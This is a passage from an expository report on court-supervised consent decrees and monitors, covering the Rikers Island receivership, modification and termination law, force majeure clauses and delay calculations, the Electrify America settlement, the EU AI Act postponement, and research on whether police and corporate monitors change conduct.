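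Deml can hire, fire and transfer staff, create or abolish posts, rewrite procedures in 18 areas and give orders to the commissioner, according to Infobae's *Un proceso judicial de hasta siete años buscará poner fin a la* (2026). Swain suggested seven years as a rough guide for his work and plans to return authority to the city gradually as it meets specific goals. The work could take longer, as it has in California, where a receiver has run prison medical care since 2006, though a receiver in Washington, D.C., finished after five years.

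Martin stayed on as monitor, which keeps checking separate from managing. Soon afterwards, on 1 September 2026, the chief of staff to the current commissioner, Stanley Richards, told senior managers to brief Richards before sharing any idea or work with Deml, Martin or City Hall, and to send in minutes of every conversation with the court's teams. *NYC jail reform seemed on track* (Kost, 2026) reported that Martin heard about these instructions from an anonymous tip. The department suspended the rule about minutes a day later, and Richards promised to address Martin's concerns. Swain warned the department that both teams had a right to speak to its staff directly.

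That month Martin told the court in the Nunez Independent Monitor's *Status Report* (2026) that the constitutional violations persisted and in some cases might have worsened. In October he found that guards had been following a July 2023 memo that ordered more strip searches than department policy allowed. The department should have consulted him before issuing the memo and has now agreed to withdraw it, according to *Rikers detainees were routinely strip-searched in violation of policy, monitor finds* (Kost, 2026). In early December he was still warning of an ongoing risk of harm, according to *An ‘ongoing risk of harm’ on Rikers Island persists, says federal monitor* (Lau, 2026).

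Ten months is too short a time to judge Deml. His appointment took more than ten years, including over two years after the detainees asked for a receiver. Anyone who relies on a receiver as the final threat should expect a similar wait, unless the agreement says in advance how many missed stages will trigger the appointment.

### Changing an order against the other side's wishes

New York agreed to each of the orders from 2020 to 2022. When one side objects to a change, American judges apply a test from the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail*. In that case, officials in Boston had agreed to build a jail with one person in each cell. The number of detainees grew faster than expected, and the sheriff asked to put two people in some cells.

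Lower courts had been reluctant to change a decree unless it was causing a "grievous wrong", but the Supreme Court made changes easier to get. The party that wants the change must show that facts or the law have changed significantly since it signed. If it does, the judge asks whether the proposed change suits the new circumstances. A party can't normally rely on something it expected when it signed. A shortage of money can affect how a city fixes a violation, but it doesn't justify letting it continue.

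Suppose a police department has promised to give every officer 40 hours of training within a year. The city has a fair argument for a later date if it then doubles the size of the force, but a poor one if it knew at signing that its academy had room for only half the officers.

In *Horne v. Flores* (2009) the Supreme Court went further. A federal court had found that Arizona was breaking the law by providing too little for pupils learning English, and later ordered the state to increase funding. The state argued that it had since improved teaching in other ways. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the lower courts had focused too much on whether Arizona had provided the money and too little on whether it was still breaking the law. The majority said that a court should not keep an order in force once the state has put a lasting remedy in place. The dissenters thought that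 the lower courts had already considered the improvements fairly.

The *Horne* majority worried that long orders constrain officials whom voters elect later, sometimes because earlier officials were happy to sign. This is a real drawback, but binding later officials is also a large part of a decree's purpose. Under *Rufo*, a court starts from what the party promised and asks whether circumstances justify changing it. *Horne* makes it easier for a party to argue that it now obeys the law and that the unfinished parts of its promise no longer matter.

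### Ending an order after sustained compliance

Most decrees end when the party has complied for long enough. New York's jails must reach substantial compliance and maintain it for 24 months, and the city must prove that they have done so. A waiting period like this stops a party from complying only for the final inspection. Judges can also end a decree in parts, which lets the monitor concentrate on whatever is left.

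The CityLand commentary warned in 2016 that New York might never be released from the court order on its jails. It counted 318 provisions, including one that required retraining for camera operators who failed to film guards removing someone from a cell. It argued that the city could greatly reduce violence and still fail on details like these, and noted that a 1978 decree on conditions in the same jails was still open after 38 years. It recommended that the court look at results such as injuries and review the whole arrangement every four years.

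Part of this is well supported. Martin himself told the court in 2021 that trying to carry out hundreds of provisions at once would "simply immobilize the Department". But a test based on results wouldn't have released New York, because its results got worse. Federal law also lets a prison or jail ask to end an order after two years, and the judge must agree unless the order is still necessary to correct a current violation of rights. With violence at the levels Swain found, the city could hardly have succeeded with such a request.

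### When the government loses interest

The steps that follow a missed deadline happen only if the enforcer chooses to take them. When the Justice Department dropped its police cases in Minneapolis and Louisville in 2025, the judges had not yet approved the proposed decrees, so there was no court order to keep in force. Minneapolis still had to carry out a separate agreement with Minnesota's human rights department, which has its own independent evaluator.

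A decree is harder to abandon once a judge has approved it. On 19 February 2026 Cleveland and the Justice Department jointly asked Judge Solomon Oliver to end the city's 2015 decree. The Justice Department argued that Cleveland now policed constitutionally and had resolved the problems that led to the case. There was evidence for this, as the monitor's team had reviewed 272 uses of force and found 97 percent of them necessary, proportional and reasonable, according to WVXU's *Cleveland files motion to terminate federal consent decree* (2026). Mayor Justin Bibb said he had started discussing an end to the decree in 2021, well before the government changed its policy, but that the city wasn't claiming to have finished.

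Oliver refused on 8 May, writing that the city still had "a ways to go" before it complied with all the material sections of the agreement (quoted in WYSO's *Judge rejects Cleveland’s request to end federal police consent decree*, 2026). The two sides resemble *Horne* and *Rufo*. The Justice Department asked whether the police were now obeying the Constitution, while Oliver asked whether the city had done what it promised. The city's Community Police Commission, a civilian body, had publicly opposed ending the decree, so Oliver did hear from someone who disagreed with the parties.

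Both sides may have good reason to ask a judge to end a decree. In November 2026 the department and Suffolk County, New York, asked a judge to end a 40-year-old decree on police hiring, saying that the county had complied "in all material respects" (Guion, Fuller and Baumbach, 2026, *Suffolk police and federal government ask judge to end 40-year-old consent decree*). The department has also moved to end more than 50 school desegregation decrees, according to CBS News' *DOJ says it's moving to end more than 50 decades-old school desegregation*. Some of these decrees may well have outlived their purpose, but a judge can't tell which ones from the parties' agreement alone and needs recent evidence about each school district or police force.

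A judge who keeps a decree in force still has less power if the Justice Department won't help enforce it. Oliver can hold hearings, question the city and read the monitor's reports, and he could start contempt proceedings himself. But he can't make the department investigate a breach or argue for a penalty, and judges rarely want to prosecute a case they must also decide.

The best protection is a second party with the right to enforce the order. If the US government withdrew from the New York jails case, the detainees' lawyers could carry on without it. The Illinois attorney general enforces Chicago's decree, so a change in federal policy doesn't end it. Baltimore residents have no right to enforce their decree. If the Justice Department stopped enforcing it, they would have to persuade the judge to act or bring a new case.

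## When a third party causes the delay

A party can work hard and still miss a milestone because a state agency takes too long to process a permit or a flood covers the site, and penalizing the party for that would be unfair. But long projects nearly always run into outside trouble, and deadlines would mean little if any such trouble excused missing them. Many environmental decrees therefore include a force majeure clause that excuses some outside delays but not others.

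### Inside a force majeure clause

The Delaware Sand & Gravel Landfill covers about 27 acres near New Castle, Delaware. An earlier cleanup failed to work as designed because the natural clay beneath the buried waste had gaps in it. The terms for another attempt are in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *United States of America v. Hercules Incorporated* (2022), a consent decree that the US government and Delaware filed in June 2022. A group of companies would do the work under the EPA's supervision. The main parts of the force majeure clause are:

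| Question | Rule in the decree |
|---|---|
| Which events count? | Any event beyond the companies' control that delays or prevents a required task |
| What never counts? | Lack of money, or failure to reach the cleanup standards |
| What about contractors? | If a contractor could control the cause, the companies get no relief |
| What must the companies do? | Use best efforts to anticipate the event and keep the delay as short as possible |
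| How soon must they report it? | Orally within 48 hours of knowing that it might cause delay, and in writing within five more days |
| Who has to prove the claim? | The companies |
| How long is the extension? | As long as the companies need to finish the affected task |
| What happens to other deadlines? | They don't move just because this one did |

Without the rule on contractors, the companies could blame any delay on a slow builder, since they will hire others to do most of the digging and building. A flood that stops the builder still excuses the delay, because the builder can't control it either.

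A company has to begin its best efforts before anything goes wrong. For example, a company that digs beside a river in spring has to plan for high water. If it doesn't, it can lose its claim that a delay should be excused, even though the high water was outside its control.

The written notice must explain the cause and expected length of the delay, what the companies have done about it, and whether the delay could endanger people or the environment. The EPA can then check the claim while the evidence is fresh. If the notice is late or incomplete, the companies lose the claim unless the EPA decides it can judge the claim anyway. No court can review that decision. The 48 hours can also start before the companies hear of the problem, because the decree treats them as knowing whatever their contractors knew or should have known.

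The law firm Sidley pointed out in March 2020 that deadlines like these suit a hurricane much better than a pandemic. A hurricane arrives on a particular day, but it was hard to say when a company should have known that COVID-19 would delay its work. The question affected a lot of industry, since refiners had 95 percent of their capacity under EPA consent decrees. A company is safest notifying the agency of every possible delay, but the agency then has to read many notices about delays that never happen.

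If the EPA refuses an extension, the companies have 15 days to dispute the decision. They must show that the event caused the delay, that they need the time they asked for, that they used best efforts, and that they followed the notice rules. They have to prove all four, but only that each is more likely than not, which is a lower standard than the clear and convincing evidence that contempt requires.

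Under the last rule in the table, if an outside event delays a well, the companies get more time for the well, but not automatically for the pump station that depends on it. When they claim the extra time, they need to list every later task that the delay affects.

### Three claims that failed

Courts have tended to hold parties to the exact terms of these clauses. *United States v. Alshabkhoun* (2002), reproduced in the Environmental Law Reporter, concerned Shakeab Alshabkhoun and A&A Farms, who had dug a 1,500-foot drainage ditch next to the Wisconsin River without a permit. In a 1999 decree, they agreed to restore the wetlands they had damaged. Once the EPA approved their plan, they had 105 days to hire a contractor, reshape the land and plant it. They started in November 1999 but hadn't finished when the site flooded in June 2000. They completed the digging that October and asked the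 court to excuse the delay because the ground had been too wet to work.

The court refused for two reasons. The farm had never sent the written notice that the decree required, and the flood came seven months after the work was due, so it wouldn't have mattered if the farm had finished on time. Refusing only because of the missing notice would have been harsh, particularly as the farm claimed that even the government agreed about the wet ground, but the timing of the flood makes the result much fairer.

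The farm had also tried to change the decree that spring, after its experts warned that the restoration could cause flooding. The judge answered that poor drainage was the reason for digging the ditch, so the farm had known about the problem when it signed. Penalties kept growing throughout that dispute, as the decree required if the farm lost. Including legal fees, the farm owed $507,850.40.

#### Acts of outsiders

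Atlanta's dispute was about whether a force majeure clause excuses a bad result as well as late work. The city's 1998 decree set a schedule for improving its sewers. It also imposed a $20,000 penalty for a sewage overflow in dry weather, which rose if overflows became more frequent at the same facility. Two such overflows occurred in July 1999, and third parties contributed to both.

In the first, contractors laying cable for AT&T nicked a water main. The company that ran the city's drinking water system sent an inspector, who thought the damage was minor and suggested a fuller inspection in a few days. Two days after the accident the main burst, and 2.8 million gallons of water containing partially treated sewage ended up in a creek. In the second, workers at a steel company pulled a 15-foot log out of a blocked spillway. Rainwater that had collected behind it four days earlier rushed into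 the sewers and caused a smaller overflow.

In *Upper Chattahoochee Riverkeeper v. City of Atlanta* (2000), Judge Thrash of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia described force majeure in a footnote as "a fancy term for 'it ain't my fault.'" He ruled that the force majeure clause covered delays to the improvement work but not overflows, so the city owed $40,000. The regulators had accepted a force majeure claim for a disinfection study that fell behind because there was too little rain in the summer of 1998.

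The ruling makes sense for the burst main, which the city's contractor could have repaired promptly. It is harder to defend for the log, since the city didn't run the steel company. Thrash thought the penalty might encourage Atlanta to look for other ponds that could flood its sewers. The city also worried about paying for a natural disaster, and Thrash replied that the regulators could choose not to demand a penalty. That leaves the city dependent on their goodwill. A narrow written exception for disasters would have been safer for the city without excusing a badly maintained pipe.

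#### Data and software

In *State of NY v. Allied-Signal Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York, 1997), Allied-Signal was late with a computer model for a report on how mercury behaves in Onondaga Lake and builds up in fish. It proposed to deliver a revised report in April 1997, and the state set the deadline for 15 April. In January, Allied pulled out of a progress meeting to save money. On 28 March it asked for more time, and it later blamed missing data and a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a model's results change when its inputs change. On the day the report was due, Allied said it had found a computer bug.

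The report arrived on 12 June, 58 days late, and Allied had to pay $191,000. The judge held that the problems were within Allied's control and that Allied had neither given timely notice of them nor documented them properly. According to the state, Allied had itself proposed the sensitivity analysis in 1992, and the state's expert thought it could be done in two months. Bugs are common enough that any schedule for building a model should leave time to find and fix them. Allied would have had a better argument if it had tested the model early, found a fault in software that someone else controlled, and told the state immediately.

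### Late permits and slow reviewers

A party might argue that a late permit is beyond its control, and the enforcer might reply that the party should have expected it because permits are often late. The Delaware decree avoids much of this argument with a separate paragraph on permits. The companies can seek more time if a permit comes late or never comes, provided they submitted a complete application on time and did everything else necessary. Work done entirely on the site needs no permit, which removes many possible delays at the start.

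The condition about applying on time matters because the party controls when it applies. Suppose an agency normally takes 120 days, and a company applies only 60 days before it wants to start building. A normal review would make the company 60 days late through its own fault. If the agency takes 200 days, building starts 140 days late, and the company has a fair claim to be excused for the 80 days beyond the normal review time.

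The enforcer can also cause delay. Under the Delaware decree, the EPA doesn't breach the agreement when it is late with its own tasks, but the companies can ask for more time if its lateness makes them miss a deadline. They have to ask the EPA itself, although they can dispute its answer. A company may hesitate to ask, because it would be blaming officials whose approval it will need later.

A fixed review period is more predictable. If a decree gives the reviewer 60 days and the review takes 100, every deadline that depends on it could move by up to 40 days without anyone having to make a claim. The review period should pause if the party's submission is too incomplete to review. Otherwise, the party could gain time by submitting a rough draft. Another option is to treat the reviewer's silence as approval. This ends the wait, but it is dangerous if the review is meant to protect people.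 The same problem arises when evaluators of AI systems are late.

New York took 19 months to finish commenting on Allied's first report, which Allied submitted in October 1994. In August 1995 the state identified 51 "fundamental" problems in one part of the model, but it didn't ask for corrections to the part about fish until May 1996. The state said that it made sense to fix the first part before turning to the second. Allied proposed the April 1997 date in the same month that it received the last of these comments. A party that has lost time to a slow reviewer needs to ask for extra time to make up for it when the two sides agree on the next date.

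#### A rule with no due date

If an agreement doesn't say when the regulator must act, the party may have no remedy. The EPA accused Caterpillar, Detroit Diesel, Cummins and other makers of truck engines of using software that let pollution rise on the highway but not during official tests. In July 1999, a court approved decrees that gave the companies until October 2002 to develop new engines and let them sell their old ones in the meantime. In return, the new engines had to meet a stricter limit 15 months earlier than the law otherwise required. A company that missed the date could keep selling engines if it paid a fee for each one.

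The EPA issued its final rule on the fees on 2 August 2002, two months before the deadline. Caterpillar said it had expected the rule in 1999 and that the EPA was now too late to apply it. Judge Henry Kennedy of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed in *United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc*. The decree set no date for the rule and gave a fallback formula in case the EPA never issued it. Kennedy thought Caterpillar, which knew regulation well, could have bargained for a deadline or a cap on the fees. The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Caterpillar much. It had told investors in July that the cost would be "relatively immaterial" that year, whichever fees applied.

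### Counting the days

Even if everyone agrees that an outsider caused a delay, they have to decide how far to move the deadline. Suppose a town promises to open a treatment plant 190 days from now. Laying a pipe takes 100 days and needs a permit, which should arrive today. Building a tank takes 130 days and needs no permit. Once both are finished, testing takes 60 days. The pipe therefore has 30 days of float.

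The permit arrives 90 days late. The pipe's float absorbs the first 30 days, and the opening moves by the other 60:

90 − 30 = 60 days

A 90-day extension would give the town 30 days it doesn't need. But if the pipe has its own deadline on day 100, that deadline should move by the full 90 days. A best-efforts condition may also require the town to work faster. For instance, if it could reasonably shorten the testing by 15 days, it should get an extension of only 45 days.

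Now suppose that the town's builder also finishes the tank 40 days late, for reasons the town could have prevented.

| What goes wrong | Pipe finished | Tank finished | Plant opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Day 100 | Day 130 | Day 190 |
| Permit 90 days late | Day 190 | Day 130 | Day 250 |
| Tank 40 days late | Day 100 | Day 170 | Day 230 |
| Both | Day 190 | Day 170 | Day 250 |

The plant still opens 60 days late. For the first 40 of those days, either problem would have been enough to keep it closed. Only the permit is responsible for the last 20. If the town owes $1,000 for each late day without an excuse, the bill depends entirely on the wording of the clause:

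| Rule on overlapping delay | Days excused | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse all the delay the permit would have caused on its own | 60 | $0 |
| Excuse half of the overlap | 40 | $20,000 |
| Excuse only the delay that the permit alone caused | 20 | $40,000 |

The decree in *Alshabkhoun* excused work "prevented or delayed solely by" force majeure events, which points to the last rule. The Delaware decree doesn't use "solely" in its definition and has no rule for overlapping delays. The companies would have to prove that the event justified the extension they wanted, and a judge could reasonably choose any of the three rules.

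The argument for excusing all 60 days is that the late tank did no harm, because the plant couldn't have opened any sooner. But the town would then escape a penalty for its own mistake only because an agency made a bigger one. A town that knows the permit will be late may also slow down work on the tank on purpose, perhaps to avoid paying overtime. That can be a sensible way to save public money, but it causes a problem if the permit arrives earlier than expected and the tank isn't ready. The clause could therefore require the town to tell the monitor before it slows down.

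A monitor can do this calculation only if the party regularly updates a schedule that links the tasks. If the first such schedule appears after the deadline, it will probably favour whoever prepared it.

### Electrify America

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software designed to cheat on emissions tests, including about 70,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines in California. Under a settlement, it must invest $800 million in the state over ten years to promote electric and other zero-emission vehicles. Its subsidiary Electrify America spends the money, mostly on charging stations, in four 30-month cycles of $200 million each.

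The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, has to approve Electrify America's investment plan for each cycle. Each plan must include an estimated schedule in six-month steps, according to CARB's *Staff Analysis of Electrify America's Cycle 4 Zero-Emission Vehicle Investment Plan* (2024). An outside auditor, Crowe LLP, checks the spending every year, and Electrify America meets with CARB's staff every month.

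A charging station needs a local permit and a connection from the electricity company, and Electrify America controls neither. CARB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives these totals for its fast-charging stations:

| End of year | Permit complete | Operating |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 35 | 3 |
| 2019 | 152 | 78 |
| 2020 | 207 | 152 |
| 2021 | 262 | 214 |
| 2022 | 270 | 248 |
| 2023 | 275 | 257 |
| 2024 | 271 | 268 |

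Only three stations were working at the end of 2018, six months before the first cycle ended. Electrify America reported that permits in California took 121 business days on average in 2024, compared with 87 days in 2023, and that connecting a station to the grid took 102 weeks. If one wait followed the other, the two would take about 126 weeks of a 130-week cycle. The figures are the company's own, and it has an interest in drawing attention to other people's delays. CARB notes that it is repeating the company's account.

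The delays can't have been much of a surprise by then. In its *California ZEV Investment Plan* for the third cycle, Electrify America had named permitting and the cost of grid connections as barriers, and said it approached them "with eyes wide open". If a force majeure clause required best efforts to anticipate problems, the company would have to show what it had done about these barriers as well as how long it had waited.

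The settlement handled the early delays without requiring the company to prove a claim. Electrify America could spend first-cycle money during the second cycle without a penalty, as long as it had spent the full $400 million by the end of the second cycle, which it did. This works like float for the whole programme, and it meant CARB did not have to investigate why each station was late.

CARB also started approving plans earlier. It approved the first on 27 July 2017, nearly seven months into its cycle, and each of the next three between five and seven months before its cycle began. That gave the company time to start looking for sites and applying for permits.

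California has also tried to reduce the delays themselves. A state law requires faster permits, and Electrify America would like to get them in 35 days, as CleanTechnica's *Electrify America Gives Latest Report on Efforts in California* (2023) reported. In 2024, the state's utility regulator set target times for connecting customers to the grid and gave customers a way to report delays, according to Cadmus' *Key findings from 2024 California transportation electrification programs report*. Average waits for permits and grid connections still rose that year, though the regulator's decision came too late in the year to have had much effect. Reducing delays takes longer than granting an extension, but it can help everyone who needs a permit, including companies with no settlement to comply with.

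By the end of 2024, six months after the third cycle ended, Electrify America still had about $8.3 million of that cycle's $200 million left to spend, but CARB found that the company had made meaningful progress under its plans. Its main duty is to spend the money on approved purposes, so outside delays threaten its compliance less than they would if it had promised a fixed number of stations. Electrify America says that designing and building a station costs 42 percent more in California than elsewhere in the country, partly because of the long waits. At that price, the company can meet its spending target while building about 30 percent fewer stations than the same money would buy elsewhere.

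### Moving the deadline for everyone

Judging each delay separately is slow when the same problem affects hundreds of companies. A regulator can instead extend the deadline for all of them. It then doesn't have to decide who applied for a permit on time or who used best efforts, and no company gains from having better lawyers. But companies that had no trouble also get the extra time, which can put those that spent money to be ready at a disadvantage.

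Several diesel-engine makers asked the EPA to postpone their October 2002 deadline. In April 2001 Cummins announced that it would meet the deadline, and Mack Trucks soon did the same. In June the EPA told the manufacturers that it wouldn't postpone the deadline. Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel later took the matter to court, where Cummins filed a brief against them. Cummins had invested heavily in complying on time, and argued that a delay would put it at a severe competitive disadvantage.

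The two companies said that, by the EPA's own estimates, the cost of meeting the limit had risen from between $300 and $800 an engine to $8,943. Kennedy accepted the EPA's explanation that the first estimate assumed an engine that already met the existing limit, while the second included the cost of meeting it. The EPA put the like-for-like increase at 22 percent. The decrees said that technical and financial difficulties wouldn't count as force majeure. Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel replied that they weren't making a force majeure claim, but Kennedy took the wording as proof that both sides had expected costs to rise.

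Kennedy refused to move the date, partly because a delay would have removed the level playing field that the decrees promised to companies that complied. Cummins was about to meet the deadline, which also made it difficult for its direct competitors to argue that nobody reasonably could.

Some extensions offered to everyone come with conditions. In March 2020, because of COVID-19, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave public companies another 45 days to file reports. A company that wanted the extra time had to explain how the virus might affect it, Sidley noted. This is much less work than making a full force majeure claim, but companies still have to give a reason, which leaves a record of who needed the time.

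The European Union attached no such condition when it postponed part of its AI Act in 2026. The act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for many of these systems, and a year later for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. But the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

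There was a good case for treating all the companies alike, because they needed the same standards and few could have sped up the work. Requiring each one to prove that the delay had harmed it would have created a lot of paperwork to establish something nobody disputed. But the postponement also helps companies that had made no effort to prepare, and job applicants rejected by a faulty system have to wait 16 months longer for the protection. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. A company that had prepared for August in good faith was in much the same position as Cummins would have been if the EPA had given way.

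The European Commission had originally proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that standards and other help were ready, with the two new dates as the latest possible start. The duties would then have started sooner if the standards had arrived early. However, the start would have been harder to predict, and companies that help to write the standards would have had a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates avoid both problems, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between enforcing the duties without them and postponing a second time.

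## Evidence on whether monitoring changes conduct

A schedule, a monitor and rules for delay are worthwhile only if a party behaves better with them than it would have without them. Researchers cannot observe how it would have behaved otherwise and have to estimate it, which is unusually difficult to do with monitored organisations.

The Justice Department investigates police departments that seem to be doing badly, often just after a scandal. A department that has just had its worst year will probably do better the next year even if no one intervenes, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the monitor's effect. Comparing monitored departments with unmonitored ones understates it, because the monitored ones started out worse.

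Researchers usually estimate the effect of monitoring by comparing changes in monitored and unmonitored departments. Suppose lawsuits against a monitored department fall from 100 a year to 70, while lawsuits against similar departments without a monitor fall from 100 to 85. Only the extra drop of 15 can be attributed to monitoring, and only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

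Other changes also usually accompany monitoring. The Los Angeles monitor reported in 2002 that some officers were deliberately undermining the city's decree. The city soon hired a new police chief, William Bratton, who strongly supported the decree and led the department toward compliance. Nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the monitor and how much to Bratton.

Counts of misconduct allegations can mislead. While Washington, D.C.'s police were under a federal agreement, allegations rose by an average of 15 percent a year. Officers may have been behaving worse, or the department may have become better at recording complaints. Compliance grades don't directly measure conduct either. New York's jails adopted new policies under their monitor while guards' use of force per detainee more than doubled.

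There are also few cases to study. Between 1994 and 2017, the Justice Department investigated 69 police agencies and reached settlements with 40, of which only 20 were consent decrees (Walker, 2021, *The Justice Department's Pattern-or-Practice Police Reform Program, 1994–2017*). Walker, a criminologist, reviewed the research on those settlements and found no study of the full effect on any department.

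### Lawsuits and killings

In *Police Consent Decrees and Section 1983 Civil Rights Litigation* (2017), Powell, Meitl and Worrall counted lawsuits in 23 places where the Justice Department had intervened. The suits were brought under Section 1983, the federal law that lets people sue officials for violating their rights. The study concluded that intervention may bring "modest reductions" in the risk of being sued. The reduction reached 36 percent, usually while a decree was in force, according to Improving Police's *Federal consent decrees do they work* (2017). The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the same study says the benefit may not last.

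Fewer lawsuits could mean better policing, but the number filed also depends on whether residents can find a lawyer and expect to win. Walker objects that these suits are a tiny fraction of all litigation against the police and don't reflect the general pattern of serious misconduct.

Goh (2020) measured an outcome that is harder to dispute, the number of people whose deaths involved the police. Official figures miss about half of these deaths, so Goh used Fatal Encounters, an independent database built from public records, news reports and volunteers' research. The study covered more than 900 departments from 2000 to 2016, including 36 that had some federal intervention.

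| Federal action | Change in deaths |
|---|---|
| Investigation | 27% fewer |
| Letter recommending changes, with no legal force | 85% more |
| Consent decree without a monitor | No significant change |
| Consent decree with a monitor | 29% fewer |

Goh concludes that a decree may do little to reduce deaths unless a court also appoints a monitor. No other study tests so directly whether the monitor matters, but the evidence is thin. The 36 departments are spread over several kinds of intervention, so a few cities could greatly change any of these percentages. The table also doesn't prove that monitored decrees worked better than unmonitored ones, because "no significant change" means that the data couldn't rule out zero effect, and they may not have ruled out a sizeable reduction either. Goh has elsewhere stated the result more cautiously, saying there is little evidence that decrees aimed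 at the use of force reduce killings.

The increase after advisory letters is even harder to interpret. Goh suggests that departments may have treated the letters as a mild reprimand and carried on as before, which would explain a lack of improvement but not such a large rise. Miami and Cleveland offer some evidence that letters are too weak. The Justice Department sent both cities letters in the early 2000s instead of seeking a court order. When it investigated them again, either abuse had become much worse or the first investigators had missed it, and both cities had to accept binding reforms.

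### Crime after an investigation

Opponents of federal oversight argue that officers who feel watched will do less, and that crime will rise as a result. Devi and Fryer (2020) found this pattern in cities where the investigation followed a "viral" incident, meaning a police killing or beating that drew national attention. They estimated that those cities had almost 900 additional homicides. Where no such incident came first, the amount of policing didn't change and crime fell.

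*What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety* (Campbell, 2025) examines the investigation of Seattle's police from March to December 2011, a case with little public outrage. It compares neighbourhoods where policing changed by different amounts, and Seattle with other cities. During the investigation, officers made 24 percent fewer stops on their own initiative. Serious crime didn't detectably rise, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 2 to 3 percent.

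Officers seem to have cut back on the stops that mattered least. Traffic and suspicious-activity stops made up 55 percent of all stops before the investigation but more than 90 percent of the reduction. Campbell had no data on complaints, so the study can't show whether officers also treated people better.

These findings most likely differ because a viral incident, besides bringing in investigators, can turn residents against the police and make officers reluctant to act. Either could increase crime without any federal involvement. Seattle is only one city, though, and other departments may choose less carefully which stops to cut.

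Both studies also concern the investigation, which comes before monitoring begins. In Seattle, the decree that provided for a monitor took effect in July 2012, seven months after the investigation ended. A rise in crime after an investigation, or a fall in deaths like the one Goh found, is therefore weak evidence about the effect of monitors.

Los Angeles shows how much the choice of dates can matter. Prendergast (2021) studied the city's police after a corruption scandal known as Rampart. Arrests fell by 40 percent relative to crime after the department tightened its oversight of officers in 1998, an period when officers called their approach "drive and wave". Arrests recovered when the department loosened that oversight in late 2002. Arrests by the county sheriff's department, which polices neighbouring areas, did not follow this pattern.

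Walker reports that an evaluation of the Los Angeles decree found that stops rose by 39 percent between 2002 and 2008, and concluded that the decree hadn't made officers withdraw. But 2002 was the end of the slump that Prendergast describes, so part of the increase may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway. The decree began in 2001, so the monitor was there for both the end of the slump and the recovery, and its presence alone can't explain both.

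*Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026), by PORAC, an association of California police officers, compares average crime in the three years before and after decrees in Seattle, New Orleans, Albuquerque and Cleveland, and blames the decrees for increases in violent crime. This comparison can't separate a decree's effect from that of everything else that affected crime in those years, including the scandal that led to the decree.

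The Manhattan Institute's *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working* found no appreciable effect on police conduct or on public opinion of the department, both of which the decree was meant to change. But Chicago has fully complied with only about a third of the decree, so the results may be disappointing because the city hasn't yet carried out the reforms, or because the reforms don't work. Either way, several years of monitoring did not bring quick results.

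### Companies with monitors

The best study of corporate monitors is *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023). It covers 193 agreements between the Justice Department and publicly listed companies from 2001 to 2019. Some were deferred prosecution agreements, and in the rest prosecutors filed no charges. The agreements lasted 30 months on average, and 59 required a monitor. The researchers counted every recorded violation they could find, from pollution to bribery, whether or not it resembled the original offence.

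While monitors were in place, companies that had them committed 18 to 25 percent fewer violations than companies without them. Their violations returned to the earlier level after the monitors left.

Gallo and colleagues calculate that this amounts to 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, because the average company committed 46 over the whole study. That appears to apply the percentage to nearly two decades, although the effect lasted only as long as the monitor stayed. If a company commits 46 violations evenly over 20 years, it commits about six in 30 months:

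46 ÷ 20 × 2.5 = 5.75

A reduction of 18 to 25 percent would then prevent only about one violation. That may still be worthwhile if the violation is serious, but it's a much smaller benefit than preventing a dozen.

Prosecutors were more likely to require a monitor if the offence was severe, the company hadn't reported itself or its board had few independent directors. The researchers therefore matched companies on these features and on the wording of their agreements, and got similar results. They also checked whether regulators relax when a monitor is present. EPA inspections didn't decrease, though other regulators may have acted differently.

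Monitors can also make a company's record look worse by finding violations. Bristol-Myers Squibb, a drug company, accepted a monitor in 2005 after prosecutors accused it of securities fraud. The monitor uncovered unrelated antitrust violations, and the chief executive lost his job. If this happens often, the 18 to 25 percent figure understates how much misconduct monitors prevent.

Other research covers these agreements in general, with or without a monitor. *Crime and Punishment*, a study of corporate prosecutions, found that companies whose prosecutions were postponed or dropped went on to commit less crime but more regulatory violations than companies that had pleaded guilty. In *Soft on Corporate Crime*, the campaign group Public Citizen argues that the agreements don't work, citing large companies that have avoided prosecution more than once. These cases show that some companies offend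 again, but not whether prosecution would have stopped them.

Better research is difficult because monitors' reports rarely become public. Outsiders can count a company's later offences but can't see what the monitor recommended or whether the company did it, so they can't tell a poor monitor from a good one whose advice the company ignored. In a 2023 article, Root Martinez proposed a way to make monitorship outcomes more transparent, according to Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023). Even a short public statement of which recommendations each company carried out would let researchers compare monitors.

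### The cost

A corporate monitor can cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*. Gallo and colleagues estimate the direct cost at about 2 percent of a company's net income. They also found that companies with monitors became less innovative, judging by their patents, and that this continued after the monitor left, which suggests that the harm to innovation lasts longer than the benefit of monitoring.

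For police departments, the monitor is usually a small part of the cost of a decree. In 2015 Seattle spent $1.1 million on its monitor, $782,000 on a community police commission and $6.6 million on the police department's own work under the decree, so the monitor's share was about an eighth. By November 2017 the city had spent $32.5 million in total, and the decree was still in force in October 2024, more than 12 years after it began.

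Reform may pay for some of this by reducing lawsuits. Walker notes that Los Angeles paid $13.1 million to settle claims against its police in 2002 and $3.3 million in 2006. The saving of nearly $10 million is close to what the city reportedly spent each year on its reforms and monitor. But large settlements come irregularly, and claims left over from the Rampart scandal may have made 2002 an expensive year, so comparing only these two years could easily exaggerate the saving.

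### After the monitor leaves

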